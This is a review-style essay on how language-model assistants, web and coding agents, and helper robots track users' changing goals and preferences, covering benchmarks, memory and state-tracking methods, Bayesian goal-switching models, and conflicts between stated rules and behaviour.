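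Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, looked at a single change more closely, with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. In one of its 414 tasks, a chef buys four bags of onions. Partway through, the user suggests making it two bags, then accepts the change in one version and rejects it in another. The user then gives the weight of a bag (50 pounds) and the price per pound ($1.50). The right answer is $150 if the user accepted the change and $300 if not. A third version replaces the proposal with two questions about the number of bags, and a fourth has no interruption. The other tasks involve code, databases and calls to software tools.

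| | Everything in one message | Spread over a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No change proposed | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions | – | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

These are averages over eight models. The revised tasks weren't noticeably harder in themselves, since the models solved 90.9% of them when the new value was part of the question.

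Rejected proposals hurt the models' performance more than accepted ones, even though a rejection leaves the task unchanged. This may be because the models tend to use the last value mentioned. That value is correct after an acceptance but wrong after a rejection, because the user says something like "Ignore that revision" without repeating the original number.

Of the two newest models from American laboratories in that test, GPT-5.6 Luna was affected more by rejected and accepted proposals than Claude Sonnet 5. Over all 414 dialogues, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 63% to 54% after a rejected proposal and to 60% after an accepted one. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell only from 61% to 58% after a rejection and didn't fall after an acceptance. Its score was lowest (54%) when the user only asked clarifying questions, mainly because its coding score dropped from 88% to 58%. So a newer model may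 handle a change of mind well and still do worse when the user asks why a detail matters.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, IntentFlux, has many more changes per dialogue. It takes tasks with known answers and adds both values that the user later replaces and extra requirements that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept an extra requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model can't ignore the withdrawal without being marked down.

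They report both the share of tasks with a fully correct answer and a mean score between 0 and 1 that gives partial credit on some tasks. The share of fully correct answers fell for all eight models, from 58–64% when the final task came in one message to 29–45% in the easiest dialogues and 18–26% in the hardest. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 59.2% to 18.4%. The starting figures look low because a third of the 125 tasks ask for summaries or descriptions, which very rarely get full marks. A model that got only the other tasks fully right would score 66%.

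### Interrupting an agent at work

In those tests an outdated requirement can affect only what the model writes, but a web agent has also clicked buttons and filled in forms by the time the person changes their mind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called InterruptBench. Six models carried out 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. By default, the user interrupted 60% of the way through, based on how long the same agent had taken on the original request. The user added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

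The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions after an added detail, with most of the successes coming in the first ten. After a correction, it completed a little over half. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23% after an added detail.

Zou and colleagues compare these figures with runs in which the agent never received the update. Those runs almost never succeeded when the update was a correction, but succeeded much more often when it was a withdrawal, presumably because following an unnecessary condition often leads to the same answer. The comparison shows that the agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption lowered their success rate, because no agent received the full request at the start. An agent that finished 55% of the tasks after an interruption might have finished 60% or 80% without one.

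In one failed run, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive, and the agent filled in central Pittsburgh as the starting point. The user then said that they would be starting from Randyland, an art museum. An agent can acknowledge this and still report the wrong times, because the old starting point is still in the form and the website has already calculated the routes from it. In the successful run, the agent went back, changed the starting point in the form and had the site recalculate the routes.

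Later interruptions leave more to undo, but they didn't lower every model's success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the tasks when an interruption came a fifth of the way through, and on 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models succeed less often when interrupted later, but this is uncertain because they report identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

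### Is it the change or the length?

A dialogue in which the goal changes is longer than one in which it doesn't, and models often do worse in long conversations even without such changes. In an early trial of IntentFlux, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 in the easiest dialogues to 0.384 in the hardest. The average number of outdated items rose from 1.6 to 4.7, but the number of turns also rose, from 13 to 37.

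To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues wrote a control dialogue for each of the 125 test tasks. The user states every requirement in the first message and then confirms, turn after turn, that nothing has changed. The control has exactly as many turns as the changing dialogue and nearly as much text. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, got these mean scores:

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final task in one message | 0.778 |
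| Long dialogue with no changes | 0.734 |
| Equally long dialogue with changes | 0.469 |

Extra length accounts for 0.044 of the loss, but not for the other 0.265. On the 21 mathematics problems, however, the model scored 0.952 with one message and 0.667 in both kinds of dialogue. The extra turns therefore caused the whole loss on those problems, apparently because the model settled on an answer too soon.

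The control rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the changes caused the whole 0.265, because it also puts all the requirements in one place. In the changing dialogue, the model has to collect them from many messages. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that collecting them this way has a large effect. Spreading a task over several messages, with no change of goal, lowered their models' performance by 36 percentage points, and two clarifying questions lowered it by another 4. An accepted change lowered it by only 1 point more than those questions did, and a rejected change by 4 points more.

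That loss comes from one change to one requirement, and it grows with repetition. In four fairly small models, accuracy fell by 21 points after the user rejected four proposals in a row, compared with 8 points after the same number of exchanges about the existing requirement. After a decision, four more rounds of clarifying questions didn't help the models recover and lowered accuracy by about another 3 points.

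Two studies of coding agents found no such loss. Wu and colleagues gave agents running on seven models the complete history of a request before they started work. On average, the agents succeeded 78.8% of the time when the history simply stated the final requirements, 81.1% when it contained an old rule that the user had explicitly replaced, and 80.3% when it contained one that the user had cancelled. Wu and colleagues emphasise a different result: of 100 runs that succeeded with the direct statement, 35 had a counterpart that failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, because an agent that randomly fails one time in ten would fail at least one of four further attempts 34% of the time. The history that merely repeated the requirements caused the most failures. The study used only five programming tasks, so it can't rule out a modest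 effect in either direction.

The other study, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 recent models and a user who only adds or clarifies requirements. The agents completed 40.3% of the projects when they got every requirement at the start and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, went from 59.0% to 68.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the staged agents had more chances to work on the code and the user left out requests that the program already met. Still, it shows that additions don't have to lower completion rates when the agent can build on its earlier work. None of the other tests here includes a model as new as GPT-6 Astra, so how well that model handles a withdrawn requirement is an open question.

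### Treating what was mentioned as still in force

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to models treating a requirement as active because someone mentioned it, even if the user has since rejected or replaced it. They looked at dialogues that a model answered correctly without a proposal but incorrectly with one. The rejected content appeared in 60% of the wrong answers that followed a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31% of those that followed an acceptance.

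In one example, two people each complete 20 tasks, one for $0.80 per task and the other for $0.50. The user suggests raising the first rate to $0.90 and then decides against it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and reported a pay difference of $8 instead of $6. In another example, the user agrees to raise a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%.

The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples. The automatic check searched the entire response, including explanations and code comments, so it also counted answers that mentioned the rejected value only to rule it out. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often outdated content appears in *correct* answers, which would show whether 60% is unusual. The other 40% of new errors after a rejection contained no outdated content. Zhang and colleagues often saw a different kind of failure in tool calls,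 where a model picked up the new value correctly and then put it in the wrong place.

Outdated requirements can also persist through conclusions drawn from them. In the flight example, the agent may delete "Friday" from its notes but keep "hotel near the airport", which doesn't mention Friday and looks compatible with a Saturday flight. Zhang and colleagues warn that a summary of the conversation can preserve such conclusions for the same reason. To remove them, the agent has to track where each item came from.

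A model's own earlier answers are particularly likely to keep influencing it after they no longer apply. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about videos while clues arrived one at a time. When a new clue ruled out a model's latest answer, 14 open models repeated it 29% to 65% of the time, and four commercial models, including GPT-5.4, repeated it 15% to 29% of the time. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers didn't improve its accuracy. Removing or hiding those answers worked about as well as having the user point out the mistake.

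This could explain why the agents in Wu and colleagues' study handled cancelled rules so well. They read the whole history before acting, so they had no earlier answers of their own to stick to. Sticking to earlier answers can't be the only cause of lower scores, though, since Chen and colleagues' models also lost 6 to 8 points when a single message contained both a proposal and the user's decision.

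### Keeping a list of what still applies

An obvious remedy is to write down the active requirements and update the list after every message. Zhang and colleagues' system, StateForge, does this in four steps:

1. A language model acting as a tracker reads each new message and adds, replaces or deletes items on the list.
2. The list marks whether the user stated an item or the system concluded it from something else. When the tracker deletes a requirement, it also deletes the conclusions that depended on it.
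3. The system puts the updated list just before the user's latest message, where the answering model sees it last. The full conversation stays above it.
4. A final check compares the answer with the format the user asked for, and can have the model try again.

The researchers tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on dialogues of medium difficulty. (These are separate runs from the length comparison, so the 0.367 below doesn't contradict the 0.469 above.)

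| What the model had | Mean score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue alone | 0.367 | 26.4% |
| The dialogue, with older parts summarised | 0.354 | 25.6% |
| The dialogue, compressed in two stages | 0.392 | 29.6% |
| The dialogue and StateForge's list | 0.467 | 36.8% |
| The dialogue and a perfect list | 0.549 | – |
| The final task in one message | 0.778 | – |

Shortening the conversation made little difference, presumably because a summary can contain both the old value and the new one. The list helped, but perhaps not because of its careful structure. In a second set of runs, a plain recap that used as much computing scored 0.441 and the full system scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, while versions with 2 and 4 billion were clearly worse.

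Wu and colleagues propose the same sort of list for coding agents, one that marks each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, but they haven't tested it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) gives its test agents a ledger in which a later correction can override an earlier entry.

The user can also help the model follow the change by restating the whole goal. Tack and colleagues simulated this by adding a correct summary of the current request to each message. On database queries with two task switches, GPT 5.5's score rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the problem came in one message. Reminding the model to review the conversation helped less.

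Zhang and colleagues discovered the effect of restating the goal almost by accident. In a simulated environment for deliveries, shopping and travel, their original script had the user repeat the final request at the end. Qwen3.5-122B earned a partial-credit score of 0.720 with that repetition, about the same as when the goal never changed (0.697), but only 0.594 without it. The model completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so restating the goal helped it get more details right but not finish more tasks. A test in which the user restates the goal at the end can therefore hide a model's difficulty in following changes of goal.

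### Training on matched dialogues

Models solve far more of these tasks when the final version comes in one message, and Chen and colleagues use that ability to train them. They make two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets the current task in one complete message, which contains the revised task if the user accepted a change and the original if the user rejected it. The student gets the whole dialogue and writes an answer. At each word, the training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next word and adjusts the student's to be closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works from the dialogue alone.

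Across four open models, this raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers. Tool calls improved most, by 21 points, because getting one value right is often enough to fix them. Accuracy after a rejected proposal stayed low, rising from 31.5% to 38.6%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use its own reasoning, rather than a separate tracker, to work out what had changed. Its mean score on dialogues with changes rose from 0.296 to 0.461, but its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718. Training may also transfer poorly to new kinds of task. Park and colleagues found that training greatly improved how models handled a withdrawn reason in the kind of problem they had trained on, but gains on other kinds were smaller and less reliable.

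### Why a perfect list isn't enough

Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 0.411 in dialogues where the user's goal changed. StateForge's list of what the user wanted recovered 0.100 of that loss. A perfect list, placed right before the model had to answer, recovered 0.182, so more than half of the loss remained.

The model with the perfect list and the model with the single message had the same information about the final task. The main difference is that the first model's input also included the old conversation, with its superseded requirements and the model's earlier attempts. Tracking the current goal better won't by itself remove that distraction.

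This is a reason to start again from the list, without the earlier conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing so with two documents. The first contains the settled requirements and any open questions. The second records the state of the work, such as which changes the agent has made and what is still failing. A booking agent would also need the second document, because a ticket on hold stays on hold even when the agent no longer has the conversation that mentions it.

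A fresh start is risky if the list is wrong, since the model can no longer go back to what the person said. The gap between 0.467 and 0.549 suggests that StateForge's lists were wrong fairly often. The person should see the list before the agent relies on it, at least when a mistake would be expensive. After "Make it Saturday morning", the agent could reply that it is now looking for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Saturday morning, and that it has taken the airport hotel off the list because she will no longer be landing late. If she wanted that hotel for another reason, she can say so before the agent cancels the room.

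## Detecting a change of goal that the person does not announce

People often change their minds without saying so. Suppose the kitchen robot is 99.9% sure that the cook is making a salad, because she has washed lettuce and mixed a dressing. Then she opens a carton of stock. She may have decided to make a stew instead, or she may have picked up the wrong carton. She may want a spoonful of stock for the dressing and then go back to the salad. Or she may never have been making a salad, and the robot inferred the wrong goal from the lettuce.

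*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation. In the first, a person has a fixed goal and sometimes takes a poor step towards it. In the second, the goal can change after any action. In the third, the person may visit a subgoal on the way to the final goal.

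### One surprising action

Suppose a cook at this point would open the stock 5% of the time if she were making a salad and 80% of the time if she were making a stew. If the robot assumes that goals never change, this action lowers the probability of salad from 99.9% to 98%. A second action with the same likelihoods lowers it only to 80%. The robot is slow to detect the change because everything she did before changing her mind still counts fully in favour of salad.

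A switching probability corrects this. It is the chance, assumed by the robot, that her goal changes between one step and the next. If it is 5%, the robot moves 5% of each goal's probability to the other goal before it considers her latest action. Salad drops from 99.9% to 94.9%, and the action then gives

$$P(\text{salad} \mid \text{stock}) = \frac{0.949 \times 0.05}{0.949 \times 0.05 + 0.051 \times 0.8} = 0.54$$

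After a second such action, the robot puts the probability of salad at 7%. But it does the same calculation when she picks up the wrong carton by mistake, so one mistake also lowers the probability from near certainty to 54%.

The table shows how the choice of switching probability affects the estimate. In the last column, the cook's next action fits a salad just as closely as opening the stock fitted a stew.

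| Assumed chance of a change per step | Salad after one surprising action | After two | After one, then an action that fits salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 85% | 25% | 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 7% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 88% |

A robot that expects frequent changes of goal detects a real change sooner, but it is also more likely to mistake a slip for one. At 54%, it should avoid anything hard to undo, such as throwing away the lettuce, and it may be worth asking her what she is making.

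The same calculation can distinguish a change of mind from a wrong first estimate. After one surprising action, there is a 54% chance that she is still making a salad, a 45% chance that she has just switched to stew, and a 1% chance that she was making stew all along. If the robot had been only 70% sure of salad to begin with, there would be a 79% chance that she was making stew all along and a 10% chance that she had just switched. A surprising action is therefore good evidence of a change only if the robot had good evidence for the old goal.

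With more than two goals, the update is

$$P_t(g) \propto P(x_t \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\,P_{t-1}(g')$$

where $x_t$ is the latest observation and $P(g \mid g')$ is the chance of moving from goal $g'$ to goal $g$. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, use this method for a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. They set the total chance of leaving a goal at 10% per step and divide it equally among the other goals.

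In Jain and Argall's main test, 12 people with no experience of robot arms steered one towards various objects, and in some trials they changed target midway. The filter was compared with a method that used the whole path but assumed a fixed goal. After a change of target, the fixed-goal method was often confidently wrong. The filter did significantly better on a score that penalises confident mistakes, but the two methods didn't differ significantly in how often they were right. The filter also used joystick movements in a way that the other method didn't, so the switching probability may not explain the whole difference. Jain and Argall didn't test other switching probabilities.

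A switching probability also means little unless we know how long a step lasts. A 10% chance per step may be reasonable if each step is a completed cooking task, but if a robot updates ten times a second, the same probability implies a new goal about once a second.

### What the person does next

Later actions help distinguish the explanations. If the cook opened the stock by mistake, she will probably put it back and return to the salad. If she has changed her mind, she will keep doing things that suit a stew. If the robot was wrong about her goal from the start, her earlier actions should also suit a stew, which is plausible if she chopped carrots but not if she mixed a dressing.

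Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen people watched dots move through a maze towards one of three marked goals and judged which goal each dot was heading for. Some dots went round a wall even though a gap in it gave a shorter route to goal B. People then thought B unlikely, but quickly changed their minds if the dot turned towards B after passing the wall. The model with changing goals correlated with their judgments at 0.97, and the fixed-goal model at 0.82. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, because on most paths that move was enough to predict people's judgments fairly well. The rule did worse when the latest move was ambiguous and people relied on the earlier path.

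The switching probability that best matched people's judgments was 25% per step when one group judged the dot's current goal, and 65% when another group saw the path first and then judged the dot's goal at an earlier point. These figures describe what people assume about dots in a maze, so they aren't estimates of how often cooks change their minds.

The first time a person makes a detour, it can look like a change of mind. It becomes recognisable as a detour when they make it again, especially from a different starting point. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, 23 people saw up to four trips by the same dot and predicted its route from somewhere new. When every trip had detoured through the same place, they expected the next one to do so too. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the switching model, which treated each detour as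 an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes.

If the cook always adds a spoonful of stock to her salad dressing, a robot that has only a switching probability will infer each time that she may have switched to making a stew. It needs to learn that she uses stock in her dressing, which would raise the likelihood of that action under the salad goal.

### How an instruction ages

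A switching probability also makes the robot give less weight to old instructions. Suppose the cook says "I'm making a salad" and then does 20 things that would suit a salad or a stew equally well. With a 5% chance of switching at each step, the chance that she has never changed her mind is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The robot's probability of salad is higher, at 56%, because she could have switched to stew and back. Her statement is now weak evidence of what she is making.

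With the likelihoods used earlier, the estimate stays above 99% as long as her actions keep fitting a salad, because each action is new evidence for the goal she stated. An instruction becomes weaker evidence only when nothing since has confirmed it.

The chance of a change can vary over time. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which uses a similar calculation to describe movements in a grid, sets it to $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, so it falls with each step. A robot using that rule would give the cook a 5% chance of keeping one goal for the first 20 steps, but a 51% chance of keeping her current goal for the next 20. This suits someone who hesitates at first and then settles on a goal, but it makes the robot slower to notice a late change.

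None of this applies to a standing rule. Suppose the cook also said "never use peanuts, my son is allergic". That applies to every dish she makes, so switching from salad to stew doesn't affect it, and 20 steps without her repeating it aren't evidence that the allergy has gone. If the robot lowered its confidence in the rule by 5% per step, it would soon treat peanuts as probably acceptable. The robot should keep following the rule until she withdraws it or the robot learns that the reason no longer holds.

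Many requests fall between these two. A request for the cheapest flight to Lisbon should apply until the traveller has a ticket, however many steps that takes. The agent therefore needs to record what would end each requirement, as well as when the person stated it.

### Declaring a switch and keeping what still fits

When the cook switches to stew, the carrots she chopped for the salad are still useful, but the lettuce isn't. The filter described above keeps only a probability for each goal, so it doesn't record which earlier actions still matter. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, developed a method that records this. It gives the robot a list of possible recipes and many examples of the order in which people do the steps.

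1. The robot keeps several candidate sets of the cook's past actions that might belong to her current recipe. It adds each new action to all of them.
2. It checks whether each set could be part of some recipe on its list. If at least one could, it assumes that she hasn't switched. If none could, it declares a switch.
3. After a switch, it looks for earlier actions that are still relevant. It drops the least general ones first, meaning those that appear in the fewest recipes. It keeps up to three sets that fit some recipe together with her latest action.
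4. It considers what each set implies about the recipe, looks three actions ahead and chooses an action that would help with as many of the remaining recipes as possible.

Suppose the cook has washed lettuce, chopped a carrot and opened the stock, and no recipe uses all three. The robot concludes that she has changed dishes and disregards the lettuce, which only salads use. The carrot and the stock fit both a stew and a noodle soup. Both need onions, so the robot fetches them. This saves the cook a step and makes her next action more likely to be one that only one of the dishes needs, such as fetching potatoes or noodles. Ghose and colleagues call such actions differentiating actions.

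Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes. Any recipe could come first and any other could replace it, which gave 870 pairs. Some simulated people kept the same goal throughout, some changed it once and made no mistakes, and some changed it once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. They compared the method mainly with Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian filter, adapted to cooking.

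When the goal stayed the same, both methods stopped making wrong guesses roughly halfway through the meal. When it changed, the new method identified the new recipe sooner, guessed correctly more often and caused fewer unnecessary steps, whether or not the person made mistakes. Two older methods that assume a fixed goal did worse after a change, even though they also chose actions to learn more about the person.

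The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from detecting switches, because the new method differed from the filter in two other ways. It steered people towards informative actions, while the filter only observed them, and it estimated the probability of each recipe with a program trained on 300,000 examples of the same 30 recipes. A filter with that program and the ability to steer people might have done nearly as well.

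The only participant in the trial with a physical robot was one of the researchers, who began making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot helped with the parfait from then on. The filter didn't detect the switch until the final step.

Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete list of goals, and that the person and the robot have to take turns without waiting or repeating an action. These restrictions matter in a real kitchen, where a cook who invents a dish or combines two will do things that fit no recipe on the list. The robot will then wrongly infer that she has changed her goal.

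A designer can instead add an "unknown goal" to the list. *Human Intention Estimation based on Hidden Markov Model Motion Validation* (2018) does this for a robot that predicts where a warehouse worker is going. If another worker takes over a job, the system removes that goal from the list and gives its probability to the unknown goal. With more than five possible goals, though, the worker's movements no longer favoured one clearly enough, so the system reported "unknown" throughout. Reporting "unknown" is safer than making a confident mistake, but it limits how much the robot can help.

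### Switches that leave no trace

The smoothie and the parfait both need fruit and yogurt. If the person had changed their mind while fetching the berries, their actions would not have shown it, because each one still fitted the smoothie. Ghose and colleagues' robot would keep assuming a smoothie until the yogurt went into the glass.

A filter with a switching probability, by contrast, becomes less certain even when the person does nothing unusual. If it starts at 99.9% on the smoothie, with the parfait as the only alternative and a 5% switching probability, five actions that suit both recipes equally well bring it down to 79%. These actions give no evidence about whether the goal changed, so the drop comes entirely from allowing for the possibility that it did.

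An unnoticed change of goal does no harm while both goals call for the same help, such as fetching more berries. It becomes risky when the robot works ahead of the person, for example by blending fruit that should have stayed whole. Before a step that suits only one of the goals, the robot should check how long it has been since the person last did something that distinguished the two goals.

### Preferences that drift between conversations

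A person's goals can also change gradually over months of talking to an assistant. The traveller's bookings from last year may reflect a job or a budget that she no longer has. In the PersonaMem-v2 tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models got 40.1% of static preferences and 35.4% of changing ones right, though the second figure varied too widely for the difference to mean much.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in preference that follow from events in a person's life. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. She tells the assistant about the job but not the new preference. The test has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, each with six months of conversations. For each question, the assistant chooses among five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies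 usually suits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of the models' difficulty was therefore unrelated to the change in preferences.

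In a smaller test that gives clearer evidence, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. Without that sentence, the models often failed to infer the change even though they had all the relevant conversations.

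If an assistant knows only that something has happened in a user's life, the old preference is usually still the best guess. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent ratings. HorizonBench provides more information than the fact that an event happened. When three people read the conversation about the event and knew the old preference, a majority chose the intended new one for 87% of 60 questions.

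Searching old conversations doesn't solve the problem, because a conversation about a new job, for example, doesn't mention how the user likes to receive advice. A standard keyword search found the relevant conversation for 18.5% of the questions, less often than picking passages at random would have (22.1%). Keeping a running summary of the user's preferences can work better. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes one simulated user whose tastes in food changed over 20 tasks. Using a summary from which pork and spicy food were removed when she stopped wanting them earned a higher score than searching old records. But an old preference can be removed only if the model detects the change. When Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon take notes on changed preferences and answer from those notes, the models scored lower than when they read the conversations directly.

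How much evidence a system should require depends on what may have changed. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million real social media interactions. They treat a single contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible shift. A deliberate act, such as a "like", counts for one point, and a weaker signal, such as watching to the end, counts for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is deliberate and 50 if it isn't, while a short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, needs only 3 and may expire when the trip ends. In effect, they assume that tastes change more slowly than plans. They chose the thresholds to suit this dataset. Each simulated user also combines the records of about ten real people with similar interests, so some apparent changes of taste may be differences between those people.

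### Knowing that something is out of date, and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested what assistants do when a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and asked about each in three ways. The first asked directly whether the old information was still true. The second took the old information for granted, as in a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third required the assistant to use the new information, as in a request for a way to get to work this week.

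The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model in the test, with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. In some cases the new remark was about the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the others, as with the broken leg, it affected the old fact indirectly.

| | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, indirect | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, indirect |
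|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request assumes the old information | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Request needs the new information | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Whenever new information arrives, CUPMem checks its old entries, including those on related subjects. For example, after news of an injury, it checks its entries about the user's commute. It marks each entry as active or stale, and marks a subject as unknown if the old entry no longer holds and nothing has replaced it. This made it much better at rejecting outdated assumptions, but it was still worse than Gemini at using the new information in a plan.

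The label "stale" is too final for some of these cases, because the old habit may return. A user with a broken leg may cycle to work again once it heals. An assistant that deleted the habit would have to relearn it, so it would do better to suspend the entry and note why.

The low scores in the middle row are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem. If someone with a broken leg later says that they ride a bicycle every day, the leg may have healed. Their statement is newer than the injury and more explicit than anything the assistant inferred from it. An assistant that accepts the statement without comment may have forgotten the injury, but it may also be right that the person now rides, and the test counts the response as a failure either way.

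## Deciding what to follow when words and behaviour disagree

Suppose the traveller once told her booking agent, "Never book me a flight before 8 a.m." Since then she has bought three 6 a.m. flights herself. Now she asks for a cheap ticket to Lisbon, and the cheapest flight leaves at 6:10. Her rule excludes that flight, but her bookings suggest she would take it.

The rule may simply have aged, but there are other explanations, and each calls for a different response.

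| Why they disagree | What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor wording | She will get up early if it saves enough money, but she wrote "never" | Suggest a better rule, such as "not before 8 unless it saves $100" |
| A lapse | She sorted the flights by price, overlooked the departure times and regretted it | Keep to the rule and disregard the bookings |
| A changed mind | She has moved to a flat near the airport | Ask whether the rule still applies, and drop it if she says no |
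| A rule against her own impulses | She knows that cheap early fares tempt her, and wrote the rule for that reason | Keep to the rule, especially when the fare is tempting |

In the last case, the bookings show that she needs the rule. An agent that counted each booking as evidence that she wants early flights would weaken the rule just when she was relying on it.

The explanation also affects how the agent should treat a new order. Suppose she writes at midnight, "Book the 6:10." If she tends to overlook departure times, the agent can point out the time and book the flight once she confirms. If she wrote the rule to protect herself from midnight bargains, a quick "yes" may be the impulse she was worried about. The agent could hold the fare and ask again in the morning, because she can still withdraw the rule but should have the chance to do it deliberately.

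More early bookings wouldn't help the agent work out which explanation is right, because all four predict them. The agent would learn more from what happened afterwards, such as a complaint about the hour or a new home address.

### Choosing something without wanting it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have always bought only a few small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat whatever is there, so it replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those. The owner eats far more than they want to. They never stated a limit, but buying small bags was better evidence of what they wanted than emptying large ones.

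Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer wants to know about the person's mind but has data only on their behaviour. Collecting more of this data doesn't help on its own.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this happens with a model of someone watching videos. The person has an impulsive self, which goes on to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it, and a thoughtful self, which at some point has had enough. After each video, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive self continues regardless with probability $p$. A video is worth $v$ on average until the thoughtful self has had enough and nothing after that, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth $W$. If the visit is worth making at all, its expected benefit and length are

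$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Let $v = 2$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$. The person watches five videos per visit and gains 5. The site then changes its selection, and visits grow to nine videos. If the new videos stay interesting for longer ($q = 0.89$), the person's gain rises to 9. If they are only harder to stop watching ($p = 0.8$), it falls to 1. The site's records show nine videos either way. As $p$ rises, viewing grows steadily until $p$ passes 0.83, when the thoughtful self expects to lose by visiting and stays away.

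Videos that are harder to stop watching can also be better. Suppose $v$ rises from 2 to 2.8 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The benefit then rises from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 4.2 at $p = 0.8$, while visits keep getting longer. So a designer can't assume that everything people find hard to resist is bad for them. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the site to a party host, who can safely refill the salad bowl whenever it is empty but should think twice about refilling the potato chips.

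Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes, without showing, that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. Applied to the traveller, that assumption would favour her 8 a.m. rule even if she had just worded it badly. People can also be wrong about themselves when they are calm, or write down what sounds respectable. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that automatic choices are often good, and sometimes better than deliberate ones.

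They suggest comparing behaviour that involves more thought with behaviour that involves less. Their main example is an audit of Facebook. For Black and white users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by friends of the other race lower than posts by friends of their own, even after allowing for how interesting users found the posts. It showed a similar bias between Hindu and Muslim friends in India. Yet when researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed had learned from quick reactions that users didn't endorse.

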